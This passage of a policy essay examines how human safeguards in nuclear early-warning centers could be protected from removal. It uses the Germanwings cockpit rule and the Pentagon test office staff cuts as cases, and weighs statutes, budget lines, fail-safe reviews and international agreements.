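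Another cockpit rule didn't last nearly as long. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two people in the cockpit, with a flight attendant stepping in when a pilot left. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and in 2017 German airlines dropped the practice. They had a safety reason, since the swaps meant opening the secure door more often. But the practice was also much easier to drop than a binding minimum crew, because EASA had only recommended it.

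A minimum crew size for a warning center would lack some of the protection that the two-pilot rule has. Crew sizes are not public, so outsiders cannot count the officers on watch. American law also bars members of the armed forces from forming unions. At NORAD, Canada could partly make up for these missing outside checks. If the two countries agreed on a minimum, neither could formally lower it without the other knowing.

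### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. The office oversees realistic testing by the military services. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. It had 94 people before the order (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). His memo cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Hegseth also ended most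 contractor support, which involved another 100 to 200 people, and said the changes would save about $300 million a year (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts at three dates. The letter from Senator Warren's office gives a higher starting figure, 126, apparently because it counts posts differently.

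| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |

The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Even so, it had nearly six programs per civilian post in June 2025, up from three before. Staff told GAO they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to a contractor's test data for about two months. They feared the military would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

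The Pentagon's case for the cut has some merit. The military services run their own tests, and a second layer of review can delay equipment that troops need. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But Senator Warren's office wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them. The savings appear in the next budget, but it may take years, or a war, to find out whether less testing let bad weapons through.

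The law protected the office's existence and core duties but not its size, and Hegseth's order cut functions that no statute required. Public scrutiny declined too. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its annual reports from its website, and members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The watchdog group POGO posted copies of the reports.

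Outside defenders may have helped the office recover some of its posts. The number had risen from 30 to 45 by January, though it is unclear whether pressure from Congress caused this. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. "Enough" is much harder to enforce than a specific number, because the official who cut the staff can argue that the remaining staff are sufficient.

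### When should a human check go?

Organizations need to be able to remove checks that no longer help. An unnecessary reviewer could be doing more useful work, and people who defend a check may be defending their own jobs. If mammography programs had refused to change double reading, they would have missed the chance to find more cancers with less work.

Ordinary performance data reveal very little about protection against rare disasters. If a warning center removed its second reviewer and had no serious failure for ten years, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 26 percent a year. The center would need about 300 years without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 percent a year. Ten good years would therefore give a manager almost no evidence that the reviewer was unnecessary.

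Tests with simulated faults can give better evidence and could justify removing a reviewer who adds nothing. They cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of, so a good result is stronger evidence for routine work than for an attack assessment.

Some supporters of human checks prefer to compare the cost of the checks with the cost of a nuclear war. If an accidental nuclear war would cost $10 trillion, a deliberately low figure, a $3 million package of safeguards would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such a war by one in 3.3 million. This is a good reply to the claim that the safeguards are unaffordable, but the same arithmetic would justify almost any cheap measure, including one that confused crews or made them miss real attacks. Supporters still need evidence that a particular check works.

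Where errors are rare, hard to discover and impossible to reverse, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a check. For routine tracks, ordinary trials should be enough to justify removing one.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

A statute has a particular advantage in 2026 because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. The fiscal 2025 policy on AI and nuclear safeguards does not specifically protect the evidence behind a president's decision. In his 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes, General Cotton repeated the broader promise in the Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" that decision. A future STRATCOM commander could drop that promise unless Congress puts it into law.

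Congress writes exact numbers into nuclear policy when enough members care. Its defense acts have repeatedly barred the Pentagon from reducing deployed intercontinental missiles below 400, with strong support from senators whose states host the bases. Congress has set no comparable public minimum for the number of people who judge whether an attack is real.

A fixed crew size could become outdated, and publishing it might help an enemy. Congress could instead use the fiscal 2027 defense bill to require STRATCOM to set the number in a classified document and show lawmakers test results before lowering it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* already calls for wider protections in that bill.

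A protected budget line would keep commanders from spending a safeguard's money on something else, but it cannot guarantee results. Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track weapons programs, yet by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 (Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)). Money for a re-derivation console wouldn't help either if the center had no trained officer to use it. The budget line should cover a stated number of posts, and the center should have to report how many are vacant.

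The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants regular, independent fail-safe reviews, which can find weaknesses that nobody has a duty to report. The group argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind older reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. But a review can't find problems that arise after it ends, and governments can let many years pass before the next one. The United States held a major fail-safe review in the early 1990s, and Congress did not order another until 2021. A law should set the interval between reviews and require a written answer to each recommendation.

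Reports to Congress cost little, but they can become a formality. The fiscal 2026 defense act created a steering committee on AI that must meet at least every three months and report by January 31, 2027. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and could become a "box-checking exercise". Another provision seems a more useful model. It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons, and to explain why and for how long (AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*).

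A similar rule for nuclear warning could require a notice whenever a commander suspends a safeguard for more than, say, 30 days. The center's computers could count short-staffed shifts, missing second assessments and skipped re-derivations, so that reporting would not depend on officers admitting their own lapses.

Agreements between states could protect safeguards from the argument that a rival will gain by moving faster. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. For instance, the United States, China and Russia could each promise that at least two people with separate access to sensor data will assess any warning before it reaches the national leader.

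None of the three governments could easily verify that promise, because inspectors would need to enter some of the world's most secret rooms. A government might also fear that describing its checks would reveal how long it takes to respond. Yet each country has a strong reason to want its rivals to keep the promise, since a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could kill Americans. Each also has a reason to keep the promise even if a rival cheats, because a second judge lowers the country's risk of starting a war by mistake. The governments could begin by exchanging general descriptions of how they test for false alarms, without disclosing crew sizes or response times.
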